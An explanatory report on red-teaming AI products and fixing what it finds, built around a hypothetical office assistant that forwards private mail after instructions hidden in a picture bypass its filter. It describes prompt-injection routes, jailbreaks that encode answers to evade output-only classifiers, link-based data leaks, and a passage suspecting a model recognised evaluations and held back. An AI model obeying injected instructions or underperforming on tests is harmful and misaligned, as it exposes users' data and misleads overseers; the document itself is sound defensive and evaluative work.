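The firm knows only that the product released private mail after receiving a picture. An insider can trace the picture through the product by reading the code and the log. Suppose she finds that the filter checks an e-mail's text before another program extracts the words from any pictures. The model then treats those words as an instruction, and the mail program forwards the messages without the employee's approval because its programmers required approval only for new messages.

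The developer could interrupt the attack at any of these steps. Knowing the cause also helps the developer identify other inputs at risk. If the same program extracts text from scanned contracts, that text bypasses the filter too. An outsider who saw only the symptom might have recommended blocking pictures, which would have annoyed customers and still let attackers use the contracts.

The insider can't trace the model's part in the same way, but she can change one thing at a time and see whether the attack stops working. Developers also have records that outsiders lack. For example, OpenAI's automated attacker receives the full reasoning and actions of the browser agent it tests. OpenAI says these records have also revealed weaknesses outside the model, such as in its monitoring.

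### Four kinds of repair

Changing the code or configuration is often the quickest repair. The office assistant's developer could run the filter again after the program has extracted the text. OpenAI made such repairs after UK AISI found settings that let harmful material bypass OpenAI's moderation system.

A developer can also retrain the filter or the model. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that its automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections against ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a malicious e-mail led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks, released it to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. The announcement didn't include the attacks' success rates before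 and after the training, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped.

Limiting permissions reduces the damage when the model obeys an attacker. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) compares an agent to a support worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the employer caps the refunds. OpenAI argues that filters often miss well-developed prompt injections because spotting one is like spotting a lie without knowing the context. ChatGPT therefore has a separate check for attempts to send information from a conversation to a third party. When the check detects an attempt, ChatGPT either blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation.

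A stricter example is Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits or turns off useful features connecting ChatGPT to the web and outside services. OpenAI introduced it for large organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). A milder limit for the office assistant would be to require the employee's approval before it emails an address she has never written to. The developer should use such requests sparingly, because people who see them all day learn to click "yes" without reading.

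The fourth kind of repair is to redesign the safeguard itself. This usually takes the longest, but it can stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

### Blocking one attack or removing its class

The office assistant's developer could block the picture the firm sent, but the stranger could get around this by changing a few words in it. Filtering all extracted text would close the gap that every such picture exploits, although the filter would still have to recognise the instructions.

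Anthropic took the broader approach when it restructured its safeguards in response to the government testers' universal jailbreak, which had disguised harmful exchanges. In January 2026 it published *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a redesign that addressed a similar weakness. Anthropic hasn't said whether this was the same restructuring.

Anthropic's older system had one filter for the user's request and another for the model's answer. An attacker could use the request to define a code and have the model answer in it, so the answer looked harmless to a filter that checked only the answer. If Anthropic had trained that filter to recognise one code, the attacker could have invented another. Anthropic therefore replaced both filters with one that checks the request and answer together.

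Testers tried to get each version to answer eight dangerous questions in detail. Cunningham and colleagues counted a flaw as serious if an attack worked on more than five of the questions.

| Version | Queries | Serious flaws | Flaws per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One filter that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheaper version with two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
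| Final version, which also reads the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The result for the first redesign is weak evidence by itself. At the old rate, testers would have found about four serious flaws in 226,000 queries, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time. But they found only eight flaws in the three newer versions together, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, and chance is a much less likely explanation for that difference. The comparison is still rough because Anthropic changed the bounty and the questions along the way.

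Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red teamers outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version of the redesigned safeguard, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Nobody had found one for the final version when Anthropic published its results.

Reading both sides of the conversation also increased the computation the filters needed by about half. Anthropic reduced this by having a small filter screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to a larger filter. Later it used the model's own activations for the first check, which takes very little extra computation because the model has already calculated them. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final version adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests,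 down from 0.38%.

OpenAI broadened its defence against leaks through web addresses after its ban on altering addresses failed against Babo's ready-made ones. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a rule that lets ChatGPT open an address automatically only if it was already public. An independent web index with no access to users' conversations must have recorded that exact address. Otherwise, ChatGPT tries another site or warns the user. OpenAI decided that a list of trusted sites wouldn't be enough, since many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere. The company doesn't mention Babo's work, but the new rule covers ready-made addresses as well as altered ones.

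### Flaws that developers can only make rarer

Within one business day, OpenAI fixed the two software flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent. CAISI's attack also depended on hijacking the agent, which is much harder to prevent. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved. When it opened its first bug bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety problems because they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. A developer can still stop an attack that combines several flaws by fixing the easiest one. With the two software flaws fixed, a hijacked agent could no longer give the attacker control of the computer in that way.

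Suppose retraining cuts the success rate of the picture attack on the office assistant from 2% to 0.1%. A stranger who e-mails all 5,000 employees once will then get into 5 mailboxes on average, down from 100. If he e-mails each employee 15 times and the attempts are independent, he will get into about 75 (5,000 × (1 − 0.999^15)). The approval rule would protect better against repeated attempts, because he would have to fool the employee as well as the model. The developer could add the approval rule this week, move the filter next week and retrain the model over the following months.

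Making an attack harder can also make it less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that hid requests and answers from the filters. Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under the other, so a criminal who used them would get worse help. Because the two drops differed so much, attackers could probably find disguises that harm the answers less.

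### Retesting

After the repair, an engineer sends the firm's original picture 300 times, and the attack fails every time. This is weak evidence that the flaw is fixed, because the engineers knew the picture when they made the repair. A retrained filter may have learned the picture's wording, and the upper bound on the success rate from 300 failures doesn't apply to attacks that nobody tried.

A proper retest includes new wordings, similar routes into the product and ordinary work. The office assistant's results might look like this:

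| What the testers send | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The original picture | 6 of 300 succeed | 0 of 300 succeed |
| Pictures with new wordings | 6 of 300 succeed | 0 of 300 succeed |
| Instructions in a scanned contract | 5 of 300 succeed | 0 of 300 succeed |
| A picture in a calendar invitation | 6 of 300 succeed | 6 of 300 succeed |
| Harmless pictures, such as receipts | The filter blocks 1 of 300 | The filter blocks 24 of 300 |

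Calendar invitations still reach the model by a route that nobody changed, and the filter now blocks 8% of harmless pictures. An engineer who repeated only the original attack would have missed both problems and declared the repair a success. If the developer doesn't fix the wrongful blocking, customers will ask for a way to switch the filter off.

The people who found the flaw should test the repair, since they know which variations nearly worked and which they had no time to try. Babo had helped discover the first leak through web addresses, so he was well placed to see what OpenAI's repair had left open. The insiders should tell the finders exactly what they changed, or the finders may spend most of the retest working it out. A second team is also useful because the original finders may keep returning to their own ideas.

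Finders can also withhold some attacks for the retest. Transluce, one of the assessors OpenAI hired in November, reserves the right to do this in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. The developer receives enough examples to understand the flaw, and Transluce can use the rest to check whether the repair also stops attacks the developer hasn't seen. If the office assistant's testers had 60 working pictures, they could hand over 40 and keep 20. A repair that stopped all 40 but only 11 of the 20 would mean the engineers had mostly learned to block the examples they were given.

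### From findings to automated tests

Once the repair works, the developer should add the attack to a permanent set of tests that it runs before every release. Otherwise an update could undo the repair without anyone noticing. For instance, an engineer might replace the program that extracts text from pictures and forget to connect the new one to the filter.

OpenAI turned testers' findings into automated tests for DALL-E 3. Testers had got the model to produce misleading, sexually explicit and self-harm images. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI gave GPT-4 some of the testers' prompts and had it write many more. A language model passed requests to DALL-E 3, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that language model refused forbidden requests or rewrote them sufficiently. After testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice, OpenAI built tests to detect when the model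 departed from its preset voices. In 2025 OpenAI measured improvements in its monitors using the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found.

OpenAI has since automated more of this work for software flaws. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a "Defense Factory" that continuously finds, confirms and fixes vulnerabilities. According to Pogorelec, engineers there use the company's models to reproduce flaws and test repairs. For attacks on models, a current example is Gray Swan's tracker, which draws its tests from public contests.

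Automated tests become less informative as developers train their models to resist the attacks in those tests. GPT-5.6, for example, was much worse at resisting attacks that OpenAI had kept out of its training. Product changes can also make a test useless. If the office assistant stops reading pictures in e-mails, it will pass the picture test every time. A new model may also be able to follow instructions that the old one couldn't read, so the old model's pass can create false confidence.

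The developer can check a test by occasionally running it on the saved version that had the flaw. If the attack no longer succeeds at its earlier rate of about 2% on that version, something is wrong with the test. The developer should also keep some attacks out of training and add new ones after each red-teaming exercise.

### Telling other developers and the public

People who find a flaw in ordinary software usually follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish, so that users can protect themselves and other engineers can learn from the mistake. If many companies use the faulty component, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help notify them and agree on a publication date.

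An AI flaw may also affect several companies, since many products share a model. Even separate models may share a flaw, because their developers train them on much of the same public text and teach them to refuse in similar ways. But Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, found little evidence that developers publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with competitors. The finder therefore has to contact each company separately, and a competitor may never hear about the flaw.

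In 2025, Longpre and co-authors criticised the lack of a simple, shared system for reporting AI flaws. They favoured a broad definition of a flaw: any conditions or behaviour that let a system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or unwanted effects. By that definition, a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions has a flaw even if nobody attacked it.

Longpre and colleagues turned these ideas into a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, in their 2026 paper. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Most recorded the model's name but had no standard place for its version or for whether the person had used the developer's website or another company's product. Engineers need these details to reproduce a flaw. FLARE-AI has one form with six required fields. It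 can send a report to several developers, coordinators and public databases at once, and the finder chooses which ones.

This would save finders a lot of repeated work, but Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They acknowledge that a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally.

Publishing a working attack is especially dangerous when no complete repair exists. Ahmad and colleagues warn that revealing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse. But a developer with no deadline may put off the repair, and customers who don't know about the weakness can't avoid it.

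Transluce tries to balance these risks in its August 2026 policy. For security flaws in public products, including universal jailbreaks, it generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait while the developer repairs the flaw. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw. It can withhold details that would mainly help attackers, particularly if people have already downloaded the flawed model, because nobody can repair every copy. For problems such as flattery or manipulation, it decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice, since a quick repair may not exist and publicity could help customers choose a safer product.

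The option to extend the deadline is important. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI took more than 60 days to fix the flaw behind Babo's second attack, and he published in January, after the repair. After repairing the picture flaw, the office assistant's developer could tell customers which versions were vulnerable, how the instructions bypassed the filter and what to look for in their logs, without publishing a working attack picture.

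### Where to report a flaw in late 2026

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 and had rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, when it added a separate safety bounty, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Staff can move reports between the two, so a finder who picks the wrong one shouldn't lose much time. The other entries below come from the survey by Longpre and colleagues.

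| Channel | What it accepts | What to know before reporting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Pays up to $172,000 with bonuses for exceptional findings |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets and ways around bans | Excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers in occasional private campaigns |
| Anthropic's form on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | Allows anonymous reports |
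| Google's AI bounty | Three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines | Google handles harmful content through other channels |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any company's system | Can coordinate a response among several companies |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | Makes reports public but doesn't coordinate repairs |
| FLARE-AI | Almost any AI flaw | Can send one report to several organisations |

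The firm's picture attack wouldn't qualify for any of the three companies' bounties if the flaw lay only in the office assistant, so the firm should report it to the assistant's developer. If the same picture also worked against other companies' assistants, the firm could ask the CERT Coordination Center to help notify those companies.

Sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, need separate treatment. Possessing or sending one can be a crime, even to document a flaw. FLARE-AI screens for this material at the start and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

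## Judging a claim that a system has been red teamed

After fixing the picture flaw, the office assistant's developer might tell customers that "internal and external experts rigorously red teamed our product". That would be true whether a specialist firm had attacked the finished product for four months or one contractor had spent an afternoon on last year's version. A company about to connect the assistant to 5,000 mailboxes needs to know which happened.

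Real claims can be almost as brief. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and a "program of rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". In another post about the launch, OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%. But OpenAI chose the tests, and the figure doesn't show who the outsiders were or how hard they tried.

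### Ten questions to ask

A customer, journalist or regulator can put the same ten questions to any such claim:

1. Which version did the testers attack, and with which safeguards switched on?
2. Who were the testers, and what were they good at?
3. Who paid them, and who could change their report?
4. What could they see or do that an ordinary user couldn't?
5. How many hours, attempts or dollars did they spend?
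6. Which attackers did they imitate, and what counted as success?
7. What did they find?
8. What did the developer repair, and what did it decide to live with?
9. Who checked the repairs?
10. What did nobody test?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* has a longer list of questions to ask before, during and after an exercise. Two are worth adding when there is time: how much risk the developer had decided to accept before it saw the results, and whether somebody else could repeat the exercise.

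Who pays can differ between evaluations by the same firm. Gray Swan (2026), for example, runs private evaluations for AI developers and public ones that it funds itself. A developer that cites "testing by Gray Swan" should therefore state which kind it means.

Developers sometimes report how much computing went into red teaming but not how much time people spent on it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported using over 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to find universal jailbreaks automatically. One chip would need about 80 years to do this (700,000 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year). In the same passage, OpenAI credits "expert humans and external testers" with looking for gaps, but doesn't give their hours. OpenAI also says that it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them. That is good practice, but the developer is checking its own work unless the people who found the jailbreaks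 also retest the fixes.

A red teaming result is hard to judge without knowing how the testing was done. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic states that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Readers need to know what Anthropic counts as critical and how long people searched. Anthropic also says that external testing was consistent with its view of how well the model can do AI research, but the summary does not name the testers. Anthropic is more specific about its tests of the model as an agent. It ran them without the extra safeguards it uses in production, and it reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. When a developer publishes an unflattering result along with the test conditions, readers have some reason to trust its other results.

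Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose which versions they tested and when, the areas of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced decisions. This would be a decent start, but it leaves out payment, hours and who checked the repairs, which are the details most likely to embarrass a developer.

### Reading the GPT-6.2 system card

A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17 and covers Astra and the lighter Sol. The blogger thezvi goes through the card and quotes it at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) summarises the card's main results.

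UK AISI, one of the outside evaluators, published its own results two weeks later. It tested Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it and the security firm SpecterOps had spent five months building. The model had to obtain an encrypted version of an administrator's password. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If the attempts were independent, 12 successes out of 12 put the true success rate above about 78% with 95% confidence (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

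Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026) notes that the network had no cloud services, no real users and no security team watching for intruders. UK AISI still thinks its results understate what the models can do. OpenAI replied, according to RBC-Ukraine's *GPT-6 Astra прошла самый сложный кибертест британского правительства*, that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the company applied stricter safeguards at launch.

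The table applies the ten questions to the outside evaluations of what GPT-6.2 can do in biology and cybersecurity. It relies on thezvi's commentary, the press reports and OpenAI's general statements about paying assessors. The last column lists what these sources leave open, which the card's details may settle.

| Question | Reported answer | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Version | UK AISI tested a pre-release Astra without the public version's cyber safeguards | Which versions the other groups tested |
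| Testers | UK AISI and Irregular for cybersecurity; SecureBio, Sequitur Research and two experts for biology | How many people took part |
| Payment | OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever they find | Who accepted payment, and who approved the wording |
| Access | UK AISI could test without the public safeguards | Whether the testers saw the model's reasoning or only its outputs |
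| Effort | 12 attempts at Zero Energy, typically about 15 hours and $168 each | How many hours people spent, and how hard the other groups tried |
| Attackers | An intruder in a company network; someone looking for ideas for a biological attack | How skilled these attackers were, and what result would have delayed the release |
| Findings | UK AISI placed Astra at the frontier in cybersecurity, while Irregular saw no improvement on GPT-6 Astra; the biology results conflict | Why the groups disagree |
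| Repairs | OpenAI adjusted the models' refusals after early tests showed weaker resistance to jailbreaks | How much of the lost resistance the change restored |
| Checking | thezvi describes the problem as partly mitigated | Whether anyone outside OpenAI retested the models |
| Omissions | Zero Energy had no cloud services, real users or defenders | Whether outsiders attacked the safeguards in the released product |

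The last row matters most to a customer. In Zero Energy the model is the attacker and a simulated company is the target. The test shows what a criminal could do with Astra if every safeguard failed, but not how hard it would be to get past them. Biology experts who judge a model's ideas for an attack are also measuring its abilities. These tests are valuable, but they don't show that a developer's safeguards work. A reader can look for that evidence in the card's separate section on safeguards.

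The conflicting findings are also useful, because a reader who saw only one of them could be reassured or alarmed, depending on which it was. thezvi reads OpenAI's own biology tests as showing very little progress since GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur found large improvements, SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and the two experts thought the model's ideas for threats were weak. In cybersecurity, Irregular's scores showed no improvement, yet Infobae reports that in the firm's evaluation Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. One of these flaws let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission.

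thezvi suspects that Astra recognised some of the biology tests and held back. OpenAI does report that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than its predecessor. But this wouldn't easily explain Sequitur's result, and the groups may simply have measured different skills. If the model did hold back, adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't help much.

Outsiders' work can also take up little of a long document. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research fill about four of the roughly 50 pages on the model's alignment and how well its behaviour can be monitored. Such a small share is a good reason to look for the testers' own reports, although page counts are a poor measure of quality.

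### Is it security theatre?

A red-teaming exercise could be security theatre, which makes people feel safer without making them much safer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examines six exercises from the first years of AI red teaming, including the DEF CON contest and those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. All six revealed problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Developers or organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour for only half of the exercises, and nobody published the full cost.

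The researchers also found that time limits pushed testers towards easy targets. Crowd workers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept attacking the same area because it reliably produced harmful answers. Experts had far longer, and two of the exercises lasted six or seven months. The researchers doubt that an internal team, with its conflicting interests, would ever recommend blocking a release. An outside team might recommend it but usually has no power to enforce it.

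Their survey of 104 research papers also shows an imbalance in the harms studied. Sixty-nine papers studied only harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, while 19 studied only harms that nearly everyone would recognise, such as leaks of private data. The survey is more than two years old, and research on prompt injection has grown since. But if the office assistant's developer had copied its tests from those papers, it might have spent weeks checking for rude answers and hardly any time checking whether an attacker could steal mail.

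The researchers conclude that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater". But in every case they examined, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they accept that companies may use it effectively in private.

None of the six exercises led to a decision against release, but this is weaker evidence of theatre than it seems. A building inspector who finds a faulty fire door usually orders a new door instead of demolishing the building. The repair does have to work, and the researchers often couldn't tell whether it did because developers gave so few details. A claim of red teaming is therefore most open to the charge of theatre when it doesn't say what was repaired and who checked the repairs.

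CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent is a good counterexample, because it led OpenAI to fix two software flaws, which made the product safer. But the account comes from the developer, which is more likely to write about a successful collaboration than about one whose advice it ignored.

### What attacks on a finished model miss

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a different criticism in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They conducted 26 interviews, observed three public red-teaming events and found that most exercises follow the same pattern. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system, ask them to provoke bad behaviour and analyse the results. The testers work mostly by writing prompts.

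Singh and colleagues consider prompting valuable, but it can't reveal much about the company that built the model or the places where people use it. They point to research on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which traced the disasters partly to routine practices. Something similar could happen with the office assistant if the developer's sales staff switch on every permission to make demonstrations run smoothly, then leave the settings that way for the customer. A red team that tests the recommended settings will miss this problem, so somebody has to ask the sales staff how they set up new accounts.

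The report also criticises how little influence the public has. At public events, people can attack a system that a company has already built, but they have no say in whether to build it or what counts as harm. Singh and colleagues think the events help people learn how AI systems fail, but a developer shouldn't present them as evidence that the public approves of the system.

Majumdar and colleagues propose red teaming at seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. Retirement is easy to forget, but after a customer stops using the office assistant, copies of employees' mail may remain in the developer's backups, where no test of the current product will find them. They also want teams to consider slow effects, such as changes in how users behave. They argue that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless an organisation tracks each finding, repairs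 the important ones and checks that the repairs cause no new problems.

These criticisms are persuasive about what prompting misses, but less so about whether a red team should do all the extra work. Majumdar and colleagues argue from principle and from experience in computer security, and don't report a trial of their scheme. They acknowledge that methods from computer security may not carry over to AI, since models behave less predictably than ordinary software. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* already criticizes the term as vague, and a broader definition could make it even vaguer. A developer can avoid this by describing each activity separately, for example by reporting that a firm attacked the product for six weeks, that an auditor reviewed how staff set up accounts, and that nobody studied the effects on customers' employees.

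### Results go out of date

Ahmad and colleagues, writing for a developer, warn that models and products often change after release, so an earlier exercise may underestimate a risk or describe one that no longer exists. In September, for example, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as much more resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessors. Eleven weeks later it released GPT-6.2, which had resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests. A customer who had relied on the September claim would have needed new evidence by November.

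Red-teaming results can go out of date even if the product doesn't change, because attackers get better tools. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. Engadget reports that after seeing these results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A red-teaming claim should therefore include the date of the test. A customer of the office assistant could reasonably ask for a new test after every major update, and at least once a year if nothing changes.

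Repeating a red teaming exercise is expensive. As models improve, qualified testers become scarcer and breaking the safeguards may take longer. The few people who qualify often have research or business interests, and Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access to a model could give them an unfair advantage over competitors. A developer can reduce this problem by asking testers to declare their interests, but excluding everyone who has any might leave nobody able to do the work. Ahmad and colleagues expect automated attacks to free people to work on the most valuable questions.

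### What the law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. Singh and colleagues describe the Act as mandating red teaming, which is roughly right, since attacking a model is most of what developers mean by the term.

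However, Article 55 doesn't require outside testers or set a minimum number of hours, so a developer could comply using only its own staff. An annex to the Act calls for developers to describe any internal or external adversarial testing in their technical documentation, but that documentation goes to regulators on request and needn't be public. The duty also concerns the model, so it wouldn't by itself require anyone to test the office assistant's mail filter or permissions. Article 55 doesn't apply to the developer of the assistant's model unless that model is among the most capable.

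The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further, because developers that sign it agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as doing their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. The evaluators must receive adequate access, information and time, and they can cite the code's guideline of 20 business days when they ask for time.

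An evaluation under the EU code isn't necessarily red teaming. The code lists red teaming as one of several methods, alongside benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. An outside evaluator who runs a fixed set of biology questions may do a sound evaluation without anyone acting as an attacker. A customer who hears that a model "underwent independent evaluation under the EU code" should ask whether the evaluators changed their approach when the model refused.

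The audit that Illinois's SB 315 requires counts as red teaming only if the auditor also attacks the system. An audit can still answer some of the ten questions better than an attack could, because an auditor with access to contracts and internal records can establish who paid the testers, how long they worked, which flaws the developer fixed and who checked the fixes. But an auditor who only confirms that the exercise took place could approve one in which the red team hardly tried.
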